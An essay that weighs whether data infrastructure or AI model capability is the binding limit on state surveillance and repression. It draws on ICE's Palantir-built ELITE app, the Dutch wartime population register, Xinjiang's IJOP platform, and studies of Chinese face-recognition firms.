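# Is Data Infrastructure, Rather Than Model Capability, the Limit on Harmful Uses of AI?

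## What does it mean to say that data, not the model, is the limit?

Researchers in AI governance disagree about whether data or model capability is the limit on harmful uses of AI. Some argue that mass surveillance and targeting depend mostly on records about whole populations, on sensors and on the systems that join them, and that a better AI model adds comparatively little. Others reply that governments already hold or can buy the data but lacked the capacity to analyse it, which AI now supplies. The disagreement matters for regulation because a government that wants to prevent these harms could restrict powerful models and the chips used to train them, or it could restrict the data, and the two approaches require very different rules.

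### Finding people in a city

In the winter of 2025–26, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests people for deportation, sent large numbers of officers into Minneapolis. To arrest particular people, the officers needed to know where those people lived. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that a new app appeared on the officers' phones during the surge. Palantir, a data-analysis company, makes the app, which is called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement).

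404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, describes an app that shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. The score runs from 0 to 100, according to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*. An officer can select one person, or draw a boundary around a neighbourhood to list the possible targets inside it.

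The addresses come from many sources. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* traces the score to data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies. Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026) names Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, as a source. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE also plans to pay millions to LexisNexis, a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal data, including to governments), for records to load into a Palantir system.

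By the government's account, AI has a modest role here. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent agency, describes in its *AI Use Case Inventory* off-the-shelf language models that extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) point out that this description fits badly with testimony that officers use ELITE to find "target rich" areas. They add that the public has no information on how accurate the tool is.

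Both sides of the dispute could cite this app. Any competent language model can copy an address out of a warrant, so ICE differs from a private citizen with a chatbot because it has the files. But ICE already held the rap sheets, and DHS says the software solves the problem that officers took too long to read them.

### The data a model learns from and the data it works on

The usual account of what goes into an AI system comes from Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The triad is data, algorithms and computing power, or compute, and Buchanan describes how they fit together in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." His example is GPT-3, a text generator from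 OpenAI. Its engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They then ran an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable numbers over that text for days on high-performance computers. In an essay that CSET excerpted, Buchanan wrote that policymakers gave data and algorithms plenty of attention but neglected compute, treating it as a boring commodity.

All the data in the GPT-3 example is training data, which a model learns from before anybody uses it. An agency looking for people also needs operational data, the data about people and places that it gives the finished model to work on. ELITE shows the difference clearly. According to DHS, outside providers trained the models on public-domain data, and no ICE records went into the training. In operation, the same models read ICE's live records, including those in its Enforcement Integrated Database.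 Without those records, the models would have no warrants to read, although their ability to read warrants would be unchanged.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of the EU's AI Act, defines training data as the data developers use to fit a system's learnable parameters, and input data as the data the system receives or collects and bases its output on.

Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish between kinds of data. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain Memo* (2025) criticizes policymakers for focusing on one component of AI data at a time, such as training data around 2017. Jason Matheny, when he directed CSET, made a related objection to people who called data "the new oil" and credited China with an advantage in it. CSET quotes him as saying that data is not "a general-purpose resource". A billion shopping records might help a company train a recommendation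 system but be useless for finding a particular tenant in Minneapolis.

Model capability here means how well a model performs a task when it has the inputs the task needs. It depends on training data, algorithms and compute. Data infrastructure, the other possible limit, consists of population data, sensors and integration pipelines.

Population data are records covering all or most people in a territory, such as registers, tax files, phone locations and biometrics. Medicaid's address list comes close to that for one part of the American population. A sensor is any device that collects data on people or places, such as a camera, licence plate reader, phone interceptor or drone. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that ICE officers have had a tool of this kind since May 2025. The tool, Mobile Fortify, is an app that compares faces and fingerprints with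 agency records. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* mentions a documented misidentification by the app, so errors also occur in the sensor layer.

Integration pipelines are the software, legal permissions and staff work that combine separate data sources and deliver the results to whoever acts on them. They are easy to overlook and expensive. Biometric Update reports that the Palantir order behind ICE's case-management system, which ELITE appears to be part of, could be worth nearly $160 million. Legal permissions can lag behind the software. US law requires a formal agreement between agencies before they run a data "matching program". Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public record of one for ELITE, though they say it is unsettled whether ELITE counts as such a program.

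### When does an input bind?

A binding constraint is the one that, if relaxed at a given cost, would raise the outcome most. The idea comes from development economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) aims to help governments of developing countries decide which reform to try first. It assigns each distortion in an economy a multiplier, λ (lambda), equal to the welfare gained by reducing that distortion slightly, ignoring any effects on other distortions. Where λ is zero, the constraint does not bind. The paper recommends first reducing the distortion with the largest λ, which may not be the largest distortion. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing by abolishing the tax if a lack of demand for investment is limiting its growth.

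In surveillance, the multiplier on an input is the extra harm that one more dollar spent on that input would cause. An agency can have very poor data and still not be limited by data in this sense, because slightly more data would not increase the harm.

How far apart the multipliers lie depends on whether one input can stand in for another. At one extreme it cannot:

harm = min(data, model)

If neither data nor model capability can replace the other, harm equals the lower of the two, measured on a common scale. If data is at 0.2 and the model is at 0.8, harm is 0.2, and even a perfect model wouldn't raise it. At the opposite extreme, each can fully substitute for the other. Harm is then a weighted sum of the two, and a good enough model can make up for any shortage of data.

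Economists have a standard formula for the ground in between. Arrow and colleagues introduced it in 1961 to describe how producers substitute capital and labour, as *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016) recounts. Adapted to this dispute, it is:

H = [a·D^r + (1 − a)·M^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

H is harm, D is data infrastructure and M is model capability. D and M are each on a scale where 1 is a reference level. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much data counts relative to the model. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to the other, a buyer minimizing costs reduces the ratio of that input to the other by σ per cent. The exponent r depends only on σ and keeps the formula short. As σ approaches 0, the formula becomes the minimum of D and M. At σ = 1 it becomes D^a × M^(1 − a), and as σ grows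 without limit it becomes the weighted sum a·D + (1 − a)·M.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much the result depends on σ. It starts from D = 0.2, M = 0.8 and a = 0.5, then adds 0.2 to one input at a time.

| Elasticity σ | Harm at the start | Model raised to 1.0 | Data raised to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
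| No limit (weighted sum) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When the elasticity σ is below 1, there is also a limit to how much better models can increase harm without better data. At σ = 0.5, even an infinitely capable model would raise harm only from 0.32 to 0.40 if the data stayed the same. When σ is 1 or higher, better models could in principle keep compensating for missing records indefinitely.

Evidence on the real value of σ is thin and comes from other fields. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a study of AI adoption in firms, uses a setting equivalent to a σ of about 0.17. At that value, a single input at 0.3 of full strength, such as poor data infrastructure, cuts the total by roughly 70%. That figure is a calibration for businesses, and reading it as a finding about police forces would be a stretch.

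Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and researchers' labour at four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Using the same 27 observations, they got 2.58, which means easy substitution, when they counted compute as raw computing power, and −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means almost no substitution, when they counted it as the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models. Anyone estimating σ for surveillance would have to choose between counting the records an agency holds and counting the records it can search, and that choice could also reverse the conclusion.

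### A worked example: a million people

Suppose an agency wants to locate a population of 1,000,000 people, and its files cover 30% of them. Record linkage, which means deciding which records in different databases refer to the same person, succeeds for half of the people in the files. The model then finds 90% of the people it could find from the linked records. This share of true cases found is called recall.

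people located = population × share covered × share of records linked × model recall

1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 135,000

With recall at 0.99 the count rises to 148,500. If the agency instead doubles its coverage, to 0.6, the count is 270,000.

A 10% improvement in any factor, including coverage and recall, adds 10% to the total. Raising recall from 0.9 to 0.99 is one such improvement. But the factors differ in how much they can still improve. A perfect model, with a recall of 1, would raise the total to only 150,000 people, while perfect linkage would raise it to 270,000 and full coverage to 450,000.

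They also differ in cost. Suppose the better model costs $1 million, and doubling coverage costs $20 million because it requires a new register. The model adds 13,500 people per million dollars and the register adds 6,750. The agency should therefore buy the model first, which makes recall the binding constraint even though it has the least room for improvement. If the model costs $3 million, it adds only 4,500 people per million, and the agency should buy the register first.

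Other starting numbers clearly support the opposite view. If the agency's old software had a recall of 0.2 because it could not read free text, it would have located 30,000 people. A model with a recall of 0.9 would locate four and a half times as many from the same records.

The example counts only correct finds and leaves out precision, the share of a system's identifications that are correct. At a precision of 0.9, the 135,000 people correctly located come with 15,000 wrong identifications. More fundamentally, the factors do not divide neatly into data and model. Older tools linked records through shared identifiers such as a name or telephone number, as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains, whereas language models can sometimes identify a person from what they wrote, with no identifier attached. A better model would then raise the share of records linked, which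 the example counts as a data factor. Some of the disagreement between the two camps may come from classifying such factors differently.

### Three different claims

People who hold that data is the limit may mean any of three things. The sufficiency claim is that modest models are enough for serious harm once the data infrastructure exists. The marginal claim is that expanding data infrastructure now increases harm more than improving model capability would. The policy claim is that governments should therefore put more controls on data and fewer on compute. Writers move easily from one claim to the next, although neither of the first two implies the one after it.

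In the first case, the illustrative agency has coverage of 0.9, linkage of 0.9 and a poor model with a recall of 0.3. It locates 243,000 people, which is serious harm if it means to persecute them, so the sufficiency claim holds. Perfecting the data would raise the number only to 300,000, while perfecting the model would raise it to 810,000, so the marginal claim fails unless the model improvements are very expensive.

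Historical cases are the natural test of whether good data is enough to enable harmful uses without advanced models. A government that carried out mass repression with simple software would be evidence that it is. It would be evidence against this if governments had rich, well-linked records and the will to use them for repression, but achieved little until better models arrived.

Testing the marginal claim requires a comparison that is harder to get. We would need to know how much results improve when the same model gets more data and when a better model uses the same data, and the price of each change. Purchases are weaker evidence. ICE's planned payment to LexisNexis suggests that the agency expects more records to be worth millions, but ICE also bought language models for ELITE. A price also reflects what the seller can charge, and a cheap model might add more per dollar than expensive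 records do.

Even if the marginal claim is true, it would not settle policy. Hausmann and colleagues wanted to relax constraints, while a regulator trying to prevent harm wants to tighten them. In the minimum formula, with data at 0.2 and the model at 0.8, data binds, so trimming the model to 0.6 achieves nothing. Cutting it to 0.1, however, would halve the harm. If agencies can easily get round data law while limits on models hold, a regulator might do better by restricting the model, even though it does not currently bind. Evidence for or against the policy claim therefore has to address whether controls keep data or models away from those who would misuse them, how easily agencies can get round those controls, and how much the rules burden everyone else.

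One can also want stricter data law without believing the marginal claim. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) notes that government attempts to get around legal restrictions on obtaining data are older than AI, and argues that AI makes it more important to close the loopholes. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, written for the privacy group EPIC, asks Congress to close them because the government wants to run AI on data it bought without a warrant. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has given a similar warning about AI assembling scattered records.

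The example supports this reasoning, since doubling coverage adds 30,000 people when recall is 0.2 and 135,000 when it is 0.9. Better models make each new database more dangerous, which is a reason to guard databases whether data or model capability is the limit. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) come closer to the full policy claim, because they also argue against rules that single out models by size or training compute.

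### Limits that are neither data nor model

Locating people is only part of arresting them. If an agency can locate 135,000 people but has only enough officers to visit 50,000, a new register or a better model will do little to increase arrests. Loftus reports that ICE added more than 12,000 employees around the time ELITE arrived, and five ICE officials said that the app comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone. Because staffing and software changed at the same time, nobody could attribute a rise in arrests that winter to the app, let alone to the data or the language models inside it.

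Money differs from the other limits because it buys all the other inputs. According to Fortune, ICE has a $30 million contract with Palantir through 2027 for ImmigrationOS, a platform to track immigrants' movements. ICE could have spent that money on officers or broker data instead.

The law can stop an agency that has everything else it needs to act. NHPR's *ICE can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge ordered immigration agents in Oregon to stop making arrests without warrants unless the person was likely to escape. The law also affects how an agency can use its data. Biometric Update argues that an address score alone does not give a judge probable cause to let officers into a home. It says this helps explain why ICE uses ELITE to choose neighbourhoods, where officers can wait on pavements and in car parks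 for people to come out.

Political will can also make data irrelevant, because officers told to make arrests without a list of targets do not need anyone's address. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Halts ICE's Use of Warrantless DC Immigration Arrests* reports that the federal judge who restricted those arrests noted such an instruction. Stephen Miller, a senior White House official, had told ICE to stop drawing up lists of targets and simply go out.

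## Can a state carry out mass repression with simple software?

The cleanest tests of the sufficiency claim come from before computers, because a government working with index cards had no model at all.

*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) collects ten cases in which officials used population data in major human rights abuses, or tried to build data systems that would very likely have aided such abuses. Six are from the Holocaust. The other four are the removal of American Indians from their lands, the internment of Japanese Americans, forced migration in Stalin's Soviet Union and the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

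Some of this data was very coarse. After Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau gave the military maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. The maps had no names, but counts are enough for an army that means to remove everyone of a given ancestry. Rwanda's register was more detailed. Local offices listed residents as Hutu or Tutsi and sent updates to the capital every month. Seltzer and Anderson conclude that the register helped the killers plan and carry out the genocide, though they add that its exact role still needed research.

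### The Dutch register

The best-studied case is the Netherlands, which completed a comprehensive population register shortly before the war. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, who directed the national statistics office, praised the register for following each person "from cradle to grave" and expected it to help local administration and social research. Germany invaded in May 1940, and in January 1941 the occupation government ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 160,820 people registered, of whom the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jews.

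The next steps were clerical. Municipal clerks copied each form onto the person's card in the local register and sent the form to a national inspectorate, which used the forms to make two copies of a separate card index of Jews. One copy went to the German office that selected people for deportation. The index took months, even with the help of 25 typists from the Jewish Council, a body the Germans had imposed on the Jewish population. The German security police did not want to wait, so they demanded lists directly from the municipalities. Officials also stamped identity cards with a "J", which let any policeman easily tell whether a passer-by was Jewish, according to the German history-education site Lernen aus der Geschichte. From July 1942 the Germans deported 107,000 people and murdered about 102,000 of them.

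About 73% of the Jews in the Netherlands died, against 40% in Belgium and 25% in France (Griffioen and Zeller's *The Netherlands* gives 74%, 38% and 25%). Historians have argued for decades about how much of this gap was due to the register. J. C. H. Blom, whose work Croes reviews, gave most weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, above all its almost complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. Seltzer and Anderson note that Jewish refugees living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering.

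Croes disagrees. He and Peter Tammes traced 126,619 people from surviving registration lists and found no difference in survival between German and Dutch Jews in the country as a whole. The lists did not include refugees who never registered, so this does not fully answer Seltzer and Anderson. His main argument is that survival varied widely between municipalities, even though they all registered Jews in the same way. In Enschede 52% of Jews survived, compared with 25% in Amsterdam and 12% in Winschoten. Croes suspects this was partly because the police hunted harder for people in hiding in some places than in others. He estimates that police caught at least 12,000 Jews in hiding in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium, from hidden populations of roughly equal size. One group of 54 Dutch Nazis, who were paid bounties, caught about 8,370 Jews, some of them in hiding.

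Griffioen and Zeller think 12,000 is too high, and they emphasize other causes. In the Netherlands, the German police had sole control of the deportations. The police handed out tens of thousands of provisional exemptions and later cancelled them, which led many people to put off hiding until it was too late. Dutch networks for hiding people grew only after the strikes of April and May 1943, by which time the Germans had already deported most of the victims.

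Croes goes too far in concluding that near-complete registration cannot explain the low Dutch survival rate. Registration was the same in every town, so it cannot explain why survival differed between towns, but it could still have lowered survival in all of them. His better evidence is Antwerp, where only 35% of Jews survived although Belgian registration was much less systematic. A determined police force could evidently do a great deal of killing without a register as good as the Dutch one. Still, Croes accepts that registration could make persecution easier, which is most of what the sufficiency claim depends on. The occupiers used the card index to plan deportations on an enormous scale, and the only analysis they needed was sorting cards by grandparents and address.

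### How the Xinjiang platform worked

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in northwest China. The Chinese government has subjected them to mass detention since late 2016, and credible estimates put the number held in "political education" camps at up to one million. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers data about residents and flags people for investigation. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplied the system.

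The most detailed account is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organization obtained a copy of the app that officials use to communicate with the platform and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers read the source code and rebuilt many of the screens. They had no password, did not connect to the police servers, and never saw the central system, which they call "largely a black box".

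Some of the platform's data came from cameras, some with face recognition or infrared, and from "wifi sniffers" that pick up the identifying addresses of phones and computers. Checkpoints and the visitor systems at the gates of schools and housing compounds also supplied data. The platform also drew on records of electricity use, petrol purchases and parcel deliveries.

People collected the rest by hand. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state-owned companies and public institutions to visit homes regularly and question the residents. The app prompted them for details such as a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car. In a parallel programme, the authorities took DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65.

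Officials used the national identity number to link all this information. Citizens need their identity card for many public and private services, so most records already included the number, and officials entered it with whatever they learned on home visits. Record linkage often fails when only a name and an old address are available, but here officials only had to look up a number. The idea is old. Seltzer and Anderson quote an officer's memoir of the San Carlos Indian Reservation in Arizona, where from 1884 every man had to wear a numbered brass tag that matched an entry in the record books. The officer found that this made it "very simple to locate a special individual".

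The data linkage in Xinjiang was incomplete. When the platform lost track of someone, it sent an official to find out why, and one of the answers the official could select was that the person had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch points out that officials would not have needed to ask if the platform had been connected to its counterparts in other provinces.

The system used rules to flag people, and the researchers found that much of it appeared to work as "simple conditional statements". For example, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, the system flagged the driver for investigation. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who seldom used their front door, had stopped using a smartphone or had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". A local official received the flag as an "investigative mission" on their phone and went to question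 the person or their relatives. On some missions, the official also had to search the person's phone for any of 51 suspicious tools, such as WhatsApp. The official then filled in a form and recorded whether the person seemed suspicious enough for the police to investigate further.

The platform used some machine learning. Some cameras recognized faces, and the app had a face-matching function from Face++ to compare people with their identity photos. But in the parts that outsiders have seen, the platform selected suspects using rules that a clerk could have applied, given the records and enough time.

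### What the leaked files add

Four internal bulletins from June 2017 show the central platform's output, which could not be seen from the app. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained the bulletins and had experts check them. One of the experts, James Mulvenon, found that they matched every template he had seen for classified Chinese documents. The Chinese government called the bulletins "pure fabrication and fake news".

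The bulletins make the platform look more ordinary than the "cybernetic brain" Mulvenon described, which replaces human judgement with artificial intelligence. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists as suspects 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card. Identifying them is a matter of counting. The committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken a foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. Producing that list required matching two databases.

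The largest search concerned Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app known in English as Zapya. According to the committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), officials compared 1,869,310 Uyghur users of the app with watch categories such as unauthorized imams, former criminal detainees and people who had stayed abroad too long, which left 40,557 names, about 2% of the users. Any database program can find the overlap between two lists, but very few governments could have produced a list of nearly two million people who used a particular app.

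The committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports what happened to the people the platform flagged in one week. Between 19 and 25 June, it flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and criminally detained 706. They put 2,096 under surveillance and could not yet detain another 5,508. At most 419 people, under 2% of the total, could have been cleared. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that the authorities judged almost everyone the system flagged to be worthy of detention. That is about right for the 18,904 people officials could reach, 87% of whom they detained.

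Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a second leak, a spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture that names more than 2,000 people whom officials sent to camps between mid-2016 and late 2018, apparently after the platform flagged them. Uyghurs abroad recognized 18 close relatives on the list. The authorities gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about 10% of the detentions. They detained about four in five of the people in that group for being related to someone who had downloaded or shared forbidden material or had already been detained. They did not accuse anyone in the group of violence.

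One woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, was on the list for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry records, to the second, four phone calls she received in March 2017 from a foreign number, and her sister answered when the researchers called that number.

### Why errors did not stop the system

Even good tests for rare targets raise mostly false alarms. If police are looking for 100 people in a population of 1,000,000, a test that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else will correctly flag 99 people and wrongly flag 9,999.

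true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Recall is 99%, but precision is only about 1%, because 99 of the 10,098 people flagged are real targets. Better models help slowly:

| Share of non-targets wrongly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

Police who cut the rate of wrong flags a hundredfold would still be wrong about half the people they arrested.

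Whether a government minds depends on what a wrong arrest costs it. Call the precision p, the value to the government of detaining a real target b, and the cost to it of detaining the wrong person c. Detaining everyone on the list is worthwhile, from the government's point of view, when:

p × b > (1 − p) × c

With the first test in the table, this holds only if b is more than 101 times c. Independent courts and a free press raise c, because wrongful arrests lead to lawsuits and scandals. China has neither, and the people officials sent to the camps had no lawyer or trial. As c approaches zero, almost any precision is good enough, so a more accurate model is of little extra use to the government.

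Xinjiang's officials had an easier task than finding 100 bombers. Official documents called for detaining everyone "who ought to be taken", and the order on the Zapya users was to put people in "concentrated training" if suspicion could not be ruled out for the moment. A rule that flags Zapya users almost always identifies them correctly. It makes errors only if the aim is to identify people who plan violence, and despite their public talk of precision, the authorities mostly did not wait to find out who did. One man on the Aksu list was in a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated".

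Errors in the records made little difference either. Bulletin No. 14 lists the problems that officials had met that week: people who had moved away, phones registered in other names, and people using the identity cards of the dead. The committee called such cases "risks within risks" and ordered officials to pursue them. It was more careful with public officials. Those whom the platform had flagged, but who had broken no rule, could settle the matter with their employer and sign a guarantee.

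Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness was itself useful, because people who cannot tell what will get them detained are always afraid. If she is right, some false alarms benefited the state, and c was negative.

A wrong flag could also remain after the investigation ended. A former detainee told Human Rights Watch that an alarm went off when he entered a mall a week after his release. When he told the police they had just released him as innocent, they advised him to stay away from public places. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, set off a similar alarm in 2019 by scanning her identity card at a mall checkpoint. She knew she could avoid the scan by saying she had forgotten her card and acting like a wealthy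 student from the Han majority, but she forgot to do so that day.

Simple software is therefore enough only if the government is willing to detain people widely. Rules like these would give it very little help if it wanted to catch 100 particular conspirators and had to leave everyone else alone, however much data it held.

### Was it the data, or the will and the manpower?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that data mattered much, because Xinjiang's leadership was determined to detain people and had a vast number of officials to send to their doors. An official who had worked with the platform gave Human Rights Watch an account in mid-2019 that supports this doubt. The official said that at first they arrested people for things like spreading terrorist videos. Later every locality had a quota, "and so we began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards, people who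 argued with their neighbours and people who were lazy.

According to Human Rights Watch, police elsewhere in China have been planning and building systems with the same basic design as Xinjiang's, without interning people on anything like the same scale. This suggests that political will decides whether mass detention happens. The comparison is rough, because Xinjiang also went furthest with the technology, and no other region took biometrics from its whole population. Timing doesn't settle the question either, because the political will and the data arrived at almost the same time. CETC announced its contract in March 2016, and the crackdown began late that year.

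Manpower is harder to separate from data, because so much of it went into producing data. The 200,000 home visitors were filling the database, so their work belongs to the integration pipeline as defined here. Counting them as infrastructure supports the sufficiency claim but also makes it less alarming, because a system that needs 200,000 people to feed and check it is an expensive way to repress people.

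With enough staff, a state can also tolerate software that makes many errors. If an official can check five people a day, the 10,098 flags in the example take about 2,020 working days, which would overwhelm a small police force but is trivial for one the size of Xinjiang's. Yet even Xinjiang ran short of staff time. The official interviewed in 2019 said that nobody could finish the verification tasks if they did them seriously. Colleagues asked leading questions ("You didn't go anywhere?"), wrote down that everything was fine and moved on. By then staff time was apparently the limit, and a better model might have eased it by raising fewer pointless flags. Xinjiang is therefore weaker evidence for the marginal claim than for the sufficiency claim.

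The data did make the repression more selective. Under Mao, the state used paper files to keep people in the places where they were registered, and police could detain anyone who strayed. Market reforms made most of those controls obsolete because the economy needed workers who could move. Human Rights Watch argues that the new system restores a Mao-era degree of control in a graded form, with some people in camps, some confined to their home area and others free to travel to work. The state could have filled the camps using only quotas and manpower, but it needed the platform to pick out Ms. T for four phone calls from her sister.

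### The system since 2019

Evidence from the following years shows more about where the platform spread than about how it works. Government reports from 2018 and 2019, which Human Rights Watch reviewed, show officials using its data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose "politically reliable" Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China. Car markets scanned the identity cards of buyers and sellers and passed the data to the traffic police. A procurement document dated January 2020 describes CETC building a platform of the same name for nearly $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. It is unclear how the police there use it.

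The repression has continued, and Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes a decade of it as amounting to crimes against humanity. Recent research on the technology relies on purchasing records. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS) that used more than 300,000 of them to trace police surveillance projects in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. These records are good evidence of what the police buy, but much weaker evidence of whether software still flags people by simple rules.

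In a separate study of Xinjiang's data centres, C4ADS (2026) examined government documents from 2024 and 2025. One is a 2024 contract for the Yanqi Vocational Technical School. A sanctioned paramilitary organization runs the school, where a system with American processors, graphics cards and face-recognition hardware tracks students' movements, meals and curfew in real time. The chips in the contract are too weak to fall under US export controls on AI chips.

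## How much does access to data improve face recognition?

The police in Xinjiang acquired data and software at the same time, so we cannot tell from their record how much each contributed. Face recognition offers better evidence. Economists have compared Chinese companies that gained access to different amounts of police video, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs hundreds of companies' algorithms on the same photographs.

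### From a photograph to a name

A face-recognition model is a neural network that turns a picture of a face into a vector, a list of numbers. Developers train it on many pictures of the same people, adjusting the network until two pictures of one person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction and pictures of different people do not. The system then compares the vector from a new picture with the stored vectors of known faces, which make up the gallery. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a and b:

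similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the new picture's vector is (3, 4) and a gallery face's is (4, 3), their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A second gallery face with the vector (−4, 3) has a similarity of 0 to the new picture.

Finally, a threshold determines what counts as a match. At a threshold of 0.6, the system would report the first face and ignore the second. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) defines a false positive as wrongly associating two people, and a false negative as failing to associate two pictures of one person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Investigators can also search without a threshold. In *FRVT 1:N Identification*, the software vendor Neurotechnology explains that the algorithm then returns a fixed number of candidates, and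 a person has to pick out the right one or reject them all.

Each step needs its own data. The faces in the training data determine how well the model tells people apart. Even a perfect model can name only people whose pictures are in the gallery. Cameras supply the new pictures. The gallery and the camera pictures are operational data, but a company that handles police video may also be able to train on it, so one camera network can supply both kinds of data.

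### Police video as training data

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied what happened to companies after they won such access. They identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make face-recognition software and matched them to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

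The economists could not see what data each firm received, so they used cameras as a proxy. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the prefecture awarding it (an administrative area below the province) had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median at the time, and "data-scarce" otherwise. Of the 919 firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency, 387 started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one.

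They then counted the new software and major upgrades that each firm registered with the government, and compared the change after a data-rich contract with the change after a data-scarce one. Their equation is:

y = Σ β₁(data-rich × time since contract) + Σ β₂(time since contract) + period effect + firm effect + error

Here y is a firm's cumulative number of products. The firm effect removes permanent differences between firms, and the period effect removes changes that hit the whole industry. β₂ measures what follows any police contract, and β₁ measures how much more follows a data-rich one. Three years after the contract, the estimates were:

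| Software made for | After a data-scarce contract (β₂) | Extra after a data-rich contract (β₁) | Extra as a share of pre-contract output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial customers | 5.8 products | 1.9 products | 20% |
| Government | 5.6 products | 2.9 products | 52% |

The two groups were not diverging before they won their contracts, which supports reading β₁ as an effect of the contract. The estimate for commercial software is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. β₂ is much larger than β₁, so most of the growth after a police contract did not depend on how many cameras the prefecture had. Data could still be a major factor, because even the data-scarce contracts gave firms some police data.

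A contract also brings money, prestige and contacts, and richer cities might have more cameras, so Beraja and colleagues tested these explanations one at a time. The result barely changed when they controlled for the contract's value, the prefecture's income per person and the kind of work the contract required. Reputation should matter less for a subsidiary whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary, but these firms also gained from data-rich contracts. The effect remained when the economists dropped contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, and then contracts in each firm's home province, where political connections might help most.

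Some of the benefit could have come from learning to manage large datasets. Firms with data-rich contracts went on to write more software for storing and transmitting data. But when the economists controlled for how much of this software a firm had made before its contract, the effect of a data-rich contract on its AI products hardly changed, so they conclude that the data, or the algorithms trained on it, mattered directly. Firms evidently valued the data too, since more of them bid for data-rich contracts, and at lower prices.

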